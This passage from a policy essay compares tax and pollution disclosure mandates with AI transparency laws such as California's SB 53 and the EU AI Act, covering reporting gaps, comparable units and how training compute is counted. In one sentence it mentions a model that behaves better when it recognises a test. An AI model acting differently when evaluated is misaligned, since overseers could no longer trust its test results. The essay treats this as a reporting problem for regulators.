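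Aliprandi and colleagues then estimated from OECD statistics that 569 groups based outside the EU should have filed, but only 20% had. Among American groups, 66 of an expected 306 published a report. The expected number may be somewhat too high because the OECD counts subsidiaries of every size. But the researchers checked average subsidiary sizes and doubt that this explains the gap. They point instead to Romania's early start, when companies had no common template and little awareness of the duty, and to its lack of specific penalties.

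Even so, the directive brought in companies that had not published before. In 2022, 36 multinationals voluntarily published figures for Romania. In 2023, 160 published them, either under the new rules or voluntarily, and 128 of those were publishing for the first time.

What they published varied widely, as the study's classification of the 164 reports shows.

| Countries shown separately | Reports | Share |
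|---|---|---|
| Romania only | 49 | 30% |
| Romania and places on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions | 10 | 6% |
| Other European countries too, but nothing beyond the legal minimum | 75 | 46% |
| At least one country beyond the minimum | 19 | 12% |
| Every country | 11 | 7% |

Aliprandi and colleagues judged 63 reports, or 38%, incomplete because they covered too few countries or left out required figures. In 35 of these, the Romanian subsidiary stated that its parent had not supplied data for the group. In another 21, companies relied on an EU clause that lets them delay publishing commercially sensitive figures. Companies cited unclear rules in three reports and gave no credible reason in four.

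Apple, Nestlé, Microsoft and Procter & Gamble were among the groups whose parent companies did not supply the data. Microsoft and Procter & Gamble published broader reports for a later year in June 2026, so some parents may start supplying it as the directive takes effect across the EU, but the directive does not require them to. A subsidiary's managers are responsible only to the best of their knowledge and ability, and a report covering one country can be legal. If the same thing happens in every member state, a reader could have 27 partial reports on one company and no way to assemble a complete one from them.

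Australia avoids this by placing the reporting duty and the penalties on the parent company, even if it is foreign. Its rules apply to groups with worldwide income of at least A$1 billion, of which at least A$10 million comes from Australia.

California's AI law is closer to the Australian approach because it places the duty on whoever trained the model. It also counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold, so a group cannot stay under the threshold by putting its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But the revenue rule only determines who must report. It does not require affiliates to share what they know with the developer. If a sister company runs the model for customers and keeps the usage records, it may learn of an incident weeks before the developer does, and the developer's 15 days start only when it discovers the incident itself. A legislature could treat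 anything an affiliate knows as known to the developer.

A foreign developer's local sales office is in much the same position as the Romanian subsidiaries. The EU's AI Act deals with this by requiring providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the authorities. The provider still has the underlying duties, and the representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking them.

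### What gets its own line

A company can file on time and cover its whole group but still disclose very little if the rules let it combine most of its business into one line. The EU directive lets companies do this for countries that are outside the EU and not on its list of uncooperative jurisdictions. Aliprandi and colleagues found that this line held 71% of profits and 74% of revenue in the 104 reports that gave some detail beyond Romania without listing every country.

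The result can look odd. In its 2023 report, the travel company Booking Holdings gave Panama its own line, although the group had no employees and only $35,000 of revenue there. A single line covers all other jurisdictions, which together had $5.8 billion of revenue and a loss of $840 million.

Most of the profits in the residual belong to the parent's home country. The 72 multinationals that did not report their home country separately had 77% of their profits in the residual, while the eight that did had only 8%. Almost all the early filers come from outside the EU. The overall share should fall once European groups report, because they already have to list their home countries separately. For American and Japanese groups, it will stay high unless the EU changes the rule.

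The list of uncooperative jurisdictions does not help much either. The EU drew it up to pressure governments that fall short of its tax standards, not to identify where companies book untaxed profits. In the Romanian data, multinationals owed 28% tax on their profits in Trinidad and Tobago, which was on the list. In Bermuda they owed nothing and made €3.5 million per employee, but companies did not have to name it in their reports. Listed jurisdictions account for only about 1% of the foreign profits that multinationals report confidentially to tax authorities.

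A rule based on size would adapt without being rewritten, because a company could not hide its largest item, whatever that item was called. American accounting standards, for example, now require public companies to separately report the income tax they paid in each jurisdiction that accounts for at least 5% of the total.

In AI reporting, the natural line item is the model, and current laws require one for each frontier model that a developer releases. Models used only inside the company are the closest equivalent to a residual category. A developer might use a new model to write its code and run its experiments for six months before selling it. The public would get a transparency report only after those six months, or never if the developer didn't release the model. Yet a model that can act on the company's own systems could cause serious harm long before its release.

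California receives confidential summaries of internal-use risks, and the law does not require a separate entry for each model. A rule could fill this gap by requiring one, at least in the regulator's version of the report, for any model that used more than 5% of a developer's training compute in a year, whether or not it was released. A developer could still train thirty models at 3% each, so the law could also cap the share of compute not covered by separate entries at, say, 10%.

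Readers of a report need to know whether it leaves anything out. The EU template has a section where companies should declare what they have omitted, but 75 of the 164 Romanian reports did not include it. In 48 of those, nothing else seemed to be missing. The other 27 had limited scope, and nobody could tell whether the company had merged its figures lawfully or withheld them without saying so. Aliprandi and colleagues recommend requiring every company to state either that it has omitted nothing or exactly what it has omitted. AI developers could make the same declaration about their list of models at almost no cost.

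### The burden on small firms

All of these fixes widen the duty to report, which makes compliance more expensive. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that disclosure mandates hit startups hardest. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the question because it invests in startups. A large company has lawyers and a policy team to prepare its reports, while a startup may not have a general counsel. Because the law punishes mistakes, the startup must spend heavily to avoid them, and the cost multiplies if each state requires different disclosures. Perault expects the industry to become more concentrated as a result.

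Reporting takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue because much of the cost of a report does not depend on the company's size. If preparing a report takes $1 million of staff time, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 10% for one with $10 million.

But thresholds already remove most of this burden. If a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $110 million. Few startups can spend that much on one model, and California's heaviest duties begin only at $500 million in revenue. Differences between state laws are a real nuisance, but they mostly affect companies that can afford lawyers to handle them.

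Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each new base model, listing details such as its release date, supported languages and scores on standard benchmarks. He would exempt startups that fine-tune another developer's model from describing how it was originally trained, because they don't have that information. That exemption is reasonable, and the American compute thresholds already have a similar effect, since a startup adapting an existing model uses far fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Extending the exemption to large developers that derive small models from their own large ones would be a mistake, because they know how the original models were trained.

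A small company doesn't necessarily pose a small risk, either. The Toxics Release Inventory exempts plants with fewer than ten full-time employees, however much they release. A headcount test would work even worse in AI, where a few dozen people with enough chips can train a dangerous model. It would be better to require less of small developers than to exempt them. California already does this for developers below the revenue line, and these lighter requirements will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If the rental price in the example fell by three-quarters, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $30 million, and many more startups could cross the threshold.

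## Choosing units and definitions that can be compared

Two companies can report on the same activities and produce figures that nobody can compare. The unit may leave out what readers care about, or the definition may be so loose that each company reads it differently. A company may change its estimation method from one year to the next, or two parts of a corporate group may both count the same thing. All of these problems arose under the older mandates, and most already affect what AI developers publish.

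### Pounds and hazard

The Toxics Release Inventory counts releases in pounds, which are easy to add up, but a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Suppose a plant releases 20,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 100 pounds of a nerve poison. Toxicologists give the solvent a hazard weight of 1 and the poison a weight of 1,000. If the plant halves its solvent releases the next year and doubles those of the poison, its total falls from 20,100 pounds to 10,200, but its hazard-weighted total rises from 120,000 to 210,000.

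| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvent (weight 1)** | 20,000 pounds | 10,000 pounds | −50% |
| **Nerve poison (weight 1,000)** | 100 pounds | 200 pounds | +100% |
| **Total pounds** | 20,100 | 10,200 | −49% |
| **Total weighted by hazard** | 120,000 | 210,000 | +75% |

The plant could truthfully announce that it had almost halved its toxic releases in a year when those releases became much more dangerous. The EPA warned readers at the front of the tables in its *2007 TRI Public Data Release* (2009) not to draw conclusions about risk from the figures or rankings alone, because neither shows whether anyone was exposed to the chemicals.

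The agency also runs a model, Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators, that accounts for toxicity and exposure as well as pounds. It first multiplies the pounds of each chemical by a toxicity weight, which reflects the risk of cancer and other long-term harm and can differ between inhaling the chemical and swallowing it. For releases to air, the model then uses local weather and details of the plant's chimneys to estimate how much of the chemical reaches each square of a grid around the plant, with squares about half a mile wide and a grid that extends about 30 miles. The final score multiplies the toxicity weight by the estimated dose and the number of people exposed, so a plant in a city scores higher than an identical plant in a desert. The score is useful only for comparisons and does not predict how many people will fall ill.

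The weights are uncertain. For effects other than cancer, toxicologists derive many of them from a reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for life without likely harm. The EPA describes this dose as an estimate, uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. In the example, if the nerve poison's weight were 100 instead of 1,000, the plant's total hazard would stay the same instead of rising, and with a lower weight it would fall.

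Weighting also cannot make up for a category that is too broad. The inventory's category for chromium compounds includes hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer when people inhale it, and trivalent chromium, which is much less toxic. The form does not separate them, so the EPA's modellers have to assume the proportion of each.

A mandate should require companies to report raw quantities and leave the weighting to a separate, published calculation. If toxicologists later revise the weight given to a chemical, anyone can then recalculate the totals for every past year. If companies had reported only a weighted total, the old totals could not be recalculated to compare with new ones.

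An AI developer could mislead readers in a similar way by averaging its safety test results. If a new model does better than its predecessor on nine tests of offensive language but worse on one test of help with biological weapons, its average may well improve. Readers need all ten results and any weights the developer used, as well as the average.

### When the figures change but the conduct does not

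A loose definition can let a company choose between very different answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures that Meta gave for the greenhouse gas emissions from training its Llama 4 models, 1,999 tons and zero. The higher figure is "location-based", meaning it reflects the power plants supplying the local grid. The lower one is "market-based" and credits Meta for the renewable electricity it buys. Meta published both, but a rule requiring only "emissions from training" would let one developer report a location-based figure and a rival report a market-based one.

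A change of method can have the same effect within a single company. Plants in the inventory often estimate a release by multiplying the amount of a chemical they handle by the share they assume escapes. A plant that handles a million pounds of solvent and assumes that 2% evaporates will report 20,000 pounds. If its engineers adopt a newer estimate of 1.2%, it will report 12,000. The new figure may be more accurate, but the 40% drop is due only to the change in method.

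Plants can also lower their reported waste by reclassifying it. They must report waste that they recycle on site, but not material that flows back into production as part of the process. A plant that starts to describe its recovery equipment as part of the process can report much less waste without changing its operations. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, surveyed plants by telephone and found that changes in operations and production levels explained only part of the reported reductions.

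Lower production can reduce a plant's releases without making the plant cleaner. To help readers spot this, the inventory's form has since 1991 included a production ratio, which is this year's output divided by last year's. If the ratio is 0.7 and releases have fallen by 30%, the plant is polluting just as much per unit as it did last year.

The government can also make figures from different years hard to compare by changing what companies must report. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that the inventory covered about 300 chemicals in its early years and more than 600 from 1995. Total releases fell slightly in the 2004 data, but the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* attributes the fall to new reporting rules for mining, citing the EPA's own analysis. Mining companies reported 14% less pollution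 under these rules, and without them the national total would have risen slightly. In the 2006 data, the total fell by 2%, to 4.25 billion pounds, but the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data* notes that this was also the first year in which plants could skip detailed reporting on amounts below 5,000 pounds.

Even when reporting rules stay the same, one unusual event can change the national trend. Reported releases rose by 5% in 2002. *Toxic Activism*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, attributes the whole rise to one closed copper smelter, whose owner had to report the debris from dismantling it as toxic waste. Without that smelter, releases fell by 3%. A rule could put one-off events on a separate line, so that readers can see the total with and without them.

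Governments can also repair a series after its definitions change. The EPA publishes a separate trend covering only the chemicals on the original list, which makes 1988 comparable with later years. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a body set up by Canada, Mexico and the United States, compares countries in the same way. Its annual *Taking Stock* reports present "matched" data on only the chemicals and industries that the national registers have in common. But matching leaves out whatever is new, such as the 300 or so chemicals added to the EPA's list after 1988, so a regulator needs to publish the full total as well.

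Companies also correct old reports, so a figure can change after someone has cited it. According to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Taking Stock 1998* (2001), Canada and the United States each locked their data on a fixed date and used the locked version for their annual summaries. Each year, both countries also issued revised databases that covered all reporting years and included later corrections.

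### Counting the same profit twice

In country-by-country reports, the most serious double counting came from dividends paid within a group. Suppose an Irish subsidiary makes €100 million before tax, pays €15 million in tax and sends the remaining €85 million to a Dutch holding company, which passes it on to the American parent. The group has made €100 million, but if each company counts the dividend it receives as profit, the report will show €270 million, with €100 million in Ireland and €85 million in each of the Netherlands and the United States.

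This distorts the comparisons that the reports are meant to support. The group's tax rate appears to be under 6% instead of 15%. The Dutch holding company may have three employees and owe no tax, so its line in the report looks like a clear case of profit shifting, even though Ireland has already taxed the money.

The OECD's original 2015 instructions told companies to exclude these dividends from revenue but did not specify whether to exclude them from profit. A holding company could therefore report €85 million of profit and no revenue. In 2019, OECD guidance told companies to exclude the dividends from profit too. This fixed later reports but made them harder to compare with earlier ones. Unless a company recalculated its earlier figures, a sharp fall in its Dutch profits around 2020 may only reflect the new instructions.

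Sales within a group inflate revenue in the same way. If a German factory sells parts to a French affiliate for €50 million, and the affiliate sells the finished product to customers for €80 million, the two countries' revenues add up to €130 million. *Advancing Corporate Tax Transparency* (Aliprandi and Borders, 2024) compares four reporting standards and finds that the OECD's confidential form and a voluntary Global Reporting Initiative standard separate sales to outsiders from sales within the group. The EU's two public standards require only total revenue, so readers of those reports cannot subtract the internal sales.

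Training compute could cause the same problem. California's rule of counting fine-tuning together with the original training makes sense for one model, but not for totals across several models built from the same original. If a developer fine-tunes ten products from a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and reports each product's total this way, the ten figures will add up to more than 2 × 10^27, even though the developer did the original training only once. A form could avoid this by listing the original training and the later additions on separate lines.

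### Fixed templates and free text

A mandate can require companies to fill in the same fields or to describe their practices in their own words. Standard fields make companies much easier to compare. Aliprandi and Borders give the example of Shell, whose report for 2020 shows more than $600 million of profit, 35 employees and no tax in the Bahamas. A reader can calculate the profit per employee, about $17 million, and compare it with that of any other company that reports the same items. Aliprandi and Borders also cite a study by Bilicka and colleagues, which found that rules requiring companies only to explain their approach to tax led them to add boilerplate without substantively changing their behaviour.

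Companies tend to disclose only what a template requires and to fill in each box with the least that will pass. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers that scores AI companies on what they disclose, had this problem when it awarded a point for any clear description of several of a model's capabilities. Wan and colleagues concluded that this rewarded useless answers, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". The index now requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for in the last stages of development.

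Templates also become outdated quickly in AI. A form written in 2023 would probably have had no box for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Free text lets a developer report such a risk as soon as it finds one. Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53, praises the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

That flexibility makes the safety frameworks hard to compare. California prescribes their subjects but not their format, so companies can use similar headings for very different commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, needed 65 criteria and 780 scores to compare 12 frameworks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

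These scores depend partly on judgement, and the benchmark was strict because it drew on long-established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The wording that Stelling and colleagues found is a more basic problem. Developers promised to act "as appropriate" or said they "may consider" a pause. They often described unacceptable risk with words such as "severe", without saying how to measure it. Several judged their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so their standards could fall together.

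Stelling and colleagues assessed these frameworks before SB 53 took effect. By July 2026, with American and European deadlines approaching, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But some still lacked numerical thresholds or did not make clear who had authority to decide. The laws may have helped make the frameworks longer, but the frameworks are not yet easy to compare.

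Even two versions of the same developer's framework are hard to compare. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published some account of what it had changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu found that for 64% of the material changes in those eight revisions, someone who read only that account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it.

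Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, leaving 70% of the weakenings unidentified compared with 52% of the strengthenings. One Google DeepMind threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example. A revision replaced it with a threshold that referred only to "historical rates", but the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

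The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases alone, and AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully identified a change or only hinted at it. The result also depends on the unit of analysis. The share falls from 64% to 49% when Zhu counts changed sections instead of changed commitments, though even 49% is a lot for a reader to miss.

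SB 53 does not solve this because it requires a developer to publish the changed framework and the reasons for changing it, but not a list of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would also meet that requirement, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for its largest. Giving each commitment a permanent number would make the list easier to check. If commitment 14 concerns outside testing in 2026, the number 14 should still refer to that commitment in 2027, even if the developer has deleted its text.

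The best arrangement is probably a short template for facts that every developer can state in the same way, followed by free text for everything else. The regulator can move a subject from the text into the template once developers have settled on a way to measure it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric used for a threshold as well as update its value. When the regulator replaces an item in the template, companies should report both the old and the new one for a year so that readers can connect the two series.

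### What the Transparency Index can compare

The Transparency Index is the closest thing to a common reporting form for AI companies that covers several years. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle any differences, and the company can respond before publication. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

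Much of the scoring changed between 2024 and 2025, so the drop of 17 points may not reflect a collapse in transparency. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the remaining 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. The group of companies also changed, as did how the researchers gathered information. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted did so in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources, and those scored about half as much on average as the companies' own, partly because the researchers had no access to unpublished information.

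Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. Of the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, as it had in 2024, and AI21 Labs had stopped publishing its training compute and the size of its training data. But nobody can say how many of the 17 points such withdrawals explain. If the researchers had scored one year's reports against both the old and the new indicators, they could have shown how much of the decline came from the stricter test and how much from companies disclosing less.

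Answers to the same question may not be comparable if the unit changes. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on the newer H100 chip, but not the number of chips. That could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 1,000 running for ten months. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss of information, though chip-hours are a better guide to total computing than the number of chips without their running time. A form that required both the number of chips and the chip-hours would have avoided the problem.

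The costs that companies report are also hard to compare. IBM put the cost of one model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, divided between computing and research, with no figure for data. Without a common definition of cost, readers cannot tell whether Writer spent almost nothing on data, included that spending under another heading, or left it out.

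The Index is more reliable as a guide to which subjects companies avoid. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing they had used for the final training run. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers also supplied example answers for the first time in 2025, which made companies' reports more alike, and IBM followed their format almost throughout. A regulator could get some of the benefit of a template by publishing a good example report.

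### A checklist for each line item

A mandate should fix the unit, boundary, period, method and treatment of past years for every figure it requires. SB 53, for example, makes large developers state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks. One developer could give the number of organisations, another the number of weeks, and a third could write only "extensively". The table shows how a regulator could turn this requirement into a comparable figure.

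| | What the rule must settle | Example: outside testing of a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | What the number counts, and whether it reflects what readers care about | Hours of hands-on testing, with full and restricted access on separate lines |
| **Boundary** | What the company includes and leaves out, and how it avoids counting anything twice | Only evaluators that the developer does not own, testing the version it released; each hour counts once, even if it covers several risks |
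| **Period** | When counting starts and stops | From the evaluator's first access until the day of release |
| **Method** | Whether the company measures or estimates, and how | Hours from access records, with a label on any estimate |
| **Restatement of past years** | What happens to old figures when any of the other answers changes | Recalculate the figures for every model still on sale, and show the old and new figures side by side |

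## Writing the compute report

A compute report states how much computing power a developer has used and for what purposes. Under current laws, it is mainly used to determine which developers are covered, since most duties apply only once training compute reaches a set threshold. Regulators can also use it to track the growth of AI capabilities, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A breakdown by use would show how a developer divides its compute between, for example, safety research and building its next model.

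### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute. For a language model, the first uses the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

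Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, counting them all would make the figure five times too high.

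The second method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the average share of that peak they achieved. If the developer ran 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the result is again 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

Utilization is the easiest of these figures to get wrong. The same run would come to 5.4 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilization and 9 × 10^25 at 50%. A developer can also use the wrong peak speed, because many chips run about twice as fast on less precise numbers. The Commission counts operations the same way at every precision, so a developer must use the peak speed for the precision it trained at.

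The Commission lets developers choose either method, or another one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If California allowed the same margin, a developer whose true total was 1.03 × 10^26 could report 8 × 10^25 and avoid any obligations. A legislature could prevent this by treating a developer as covered once its estimate plus the margin reaches the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both methods, so that a large gap between the two estimates prompts questions.

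### How later training changes the answer

Developers now do a lot of training after the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If the developer in the example uses 4 × 10^25 operations for this, the model's total rises to 1.12 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

But reinforcement learning includes two kinds of work: the model writes attempts, and the developer trains it on some of them. Each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to train on. Suppose the model writes 2 × 10^13 tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on half of them. The writing takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations and the training takes 2.4 × 10^25. A developer that left out the writing of attempts would report a total of 9.6 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold.

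California's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the attempts a model makes during that training count. The EU's general rule is broader. It covers all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the attempts should count. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Computing used for | California | EU guidelines |
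|---|---|---|
| **Original training run** | Included | Included |
| **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** | Included | Included |
| **Synthetic data that is not public** | Not specified | Included, with discarded samples |
| **Synthetic data that is public** | Not specified | Excluded |
| **Weights merged from other models** | Not specified | Included |
| **Training a larger model to distil from** | Not specified | Excluded |
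| **Failed experiments** | Not specified | Excluded if people only learned lessons from them |
| **Evaluations** | Not specified | Excluded |

### Gaps in the count

Erben and colleagues warn that developers have a reason to design around any definition of training compute. They recommend including everything by default and listing the exceptions. Five items need particular care.

**Failed runs.** A run that the developer throws away adds nothing to the finished model, so it makes sense to exclude it. But a developer could call the first half of a training run an experiment, then start the "real" run from the weights it produced. The EU guidelines prevent this by including the computing behind any weights that a model starts from. Honest developers can also get different totals after a crash, because the hardware method includes the work lost when they go back to a saved copy and the model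 method does not. A good definition would include every step whose results survive in the model's weights or training data, and list discarded work separately.

Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the guidelines require it to count the compute used to generate all 100. They exempt synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore avoid counting the compute for its own synthetic data by posting the data online shortly before training on it. With the model in the example, generating 10^13 tokens takes 8 × 10^24 operations, which is 80% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Few developers would give rivals that much useful data to avoid a report, but the law could easily remove the option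 by counting the compute for any data that the developer, an affiliate or a contractor generated, even if it is public.

A harder problem is that one batch of synthetic data may be used to train several models, and most of the batch may never be used. The form could give each large dataset its own line and list the models trained on it. All the compute used to generate a dataset would count towards the threshold for each of those models, but only once in the company's total.

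When a developer distills a large model into a smaller one, the EU guidelines count the computing the large model uses to write private training data toward the smaller model's total, but not the computing used to train the large model. Suppose training the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations, writing the data takes 2 × 10^24, and training the small model takes 10^24. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24, or 1% of the computing used to train the large model.

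Adding the large model's training compute to the small one's total would go too far, because even a tiny model that can barely hold a conversation would then count as a frontier model. A better rule would require developers to include a line that names the larger model and gives its training compute. A regulator could then decide which distilled models need a full report. The guidelines also exclude reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the same line could cover them.

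**Merged models.** A developer can merge two or more models into a new one by averaging their weights. It could train two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, merge them, and argue that no training run had passed 10^26. The EU guidelines add the two amounts together, giving 1.2 × 10^26. The definition should also count shared training only once. If both models began as copies of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and each then received another 10^25, the merged model's total is 7 × 10^25.

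The EU uses a different test when a company modifies another company's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. This spares most businesses that fine-tune a model, but a company could stay below the threshold by splitting one large modification among several subsidiaries. Adding up successive modifications by affiliated companies would prevent this.

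**Compute used after training.** Many models do better on hard problems when they generate a long chain of reasoning before answering. A developer can therefore train a model to just below a threshold and make up some of the difference by having it reason for longer. Neither threshold includes this computing, and adding it to the training total would make little sense, because the amount depends mostly on how many customers a model has. Processing 10^15 tokens for customers would take the model in the example 8 × 10^26 operations, about seven times its training compute, without making it any more capable.

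The amount of computing allowed for a single task is more informative. The example model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer and 8 × 10^17 to write a million tokens of reasoning. Developers could be required to report the largest amount that customers can use on one task and the largest amount that their own researchers can use. If a developer later trains on what the model wrote for customers, the computing used to write it should be counted under synthetic data.

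### Reporting duties since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American requirement to report on large training runs. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers had to report on their training activities, who held the model's weights and the results of safety tests, but that the order did not specify exactly what those reports had to contain. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters and their total computing power.

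In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The state laws kept the 10^26 threshold but not the duty to report the compute figure.

The EU requires a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the total, including after release, in case later training pushes the model over it.

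The EU's Code of Practice also includes a Model Documentation Form, with entries for training compute, training time and the method of measurement. The form covers much smaller models, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate either language or, from text, images or video. Developers do not have to publish the form.

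Several proposals from 2026 would require developers to report what they use computing power for, as well as how much they use. The proposals respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended making automated AI research more transparent and giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement.

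State senator Josh Becker followed in December with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing used for self-improvement, and the Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, but did not name them.

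The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input to limit, and the government could not enforce that limit without a compute report. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

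IFP, a Washington think tank, opposes a legal mandate for developers to report how they divide their computing between tasks. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, it recommended that they publish this breakdown voluntarily, and judged the commercial and geopolitical risks of doing so manageable. It would limit mandates to matters such as risk management and incidents. The problem with voluntary reporting is that few developers do it, as the 2025 Transparency Index found for training compute.

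### A breakdown by model and by use

A compute report needs one part for each model and another for the whole company. The first part gives each model's training compute in operations. The second shows how the company divided its chips' time between uses, measured in chip-hours. Counting operations would often understate the share of time spent serving customers, because chips often achieve a much smaller share of their peak speed in that work than in training. Developers own several kinds of chip, so the regulator would have to publish rates for converting hours on each kind to hours on a standard chip.

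| Line | What the developer reports | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **Each model: total** | Operations, to two significant figures | Public, at release |
| **Each model: stages** | Original training, later training and synthetic data separately, by both methods where possible | Regulator |
| **Each model: origins** | Models that supplied weights, training data or grades, with their totals | Public if those models are on sale; otherwise regulator |
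| **Each model: use** | Most computing allowed for one task, for customers and for staff | Public for customers; regulator for staff |
| **Company: main uses** | Shares of chip-hours for training, experiments, safety research, customers and everything else | Public every year; regulator every quarter |
| **Company: automated research** | Chip-hours used by AI researchers, and by the experiments they designed | Public every year as a share; regulator every quarter |
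| **Company: discarded work** | Chip-hours on failed or abandoned runs | Regulator |

Kolt and colleagues would disclose details of training runs, including compute, only to governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. That is reasonable for runs under way or planned, and for a breakdown by stage, which would help a rival copy the developer's methods. The total for a released model reveals much less. The 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the example could come from 4 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens, or from half as many parameters and twice as many tokens.

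Safety research would be the easiest line to inflate. Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, including 2 million to test for dangerous capabilities and study how its models work, and 10 million to train its chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The safety share is 2% if the chatbot training counts as product development and 12% if it counts as safety. The regulator should publish a list of activities that qualify and require a separate line for work that serves both purposes. Even then, a company could raise its share by repeating the same test thousands of times, and a low share might only mean that its safety researchers need few chips. The figure is most useful for tracking one company over several years.

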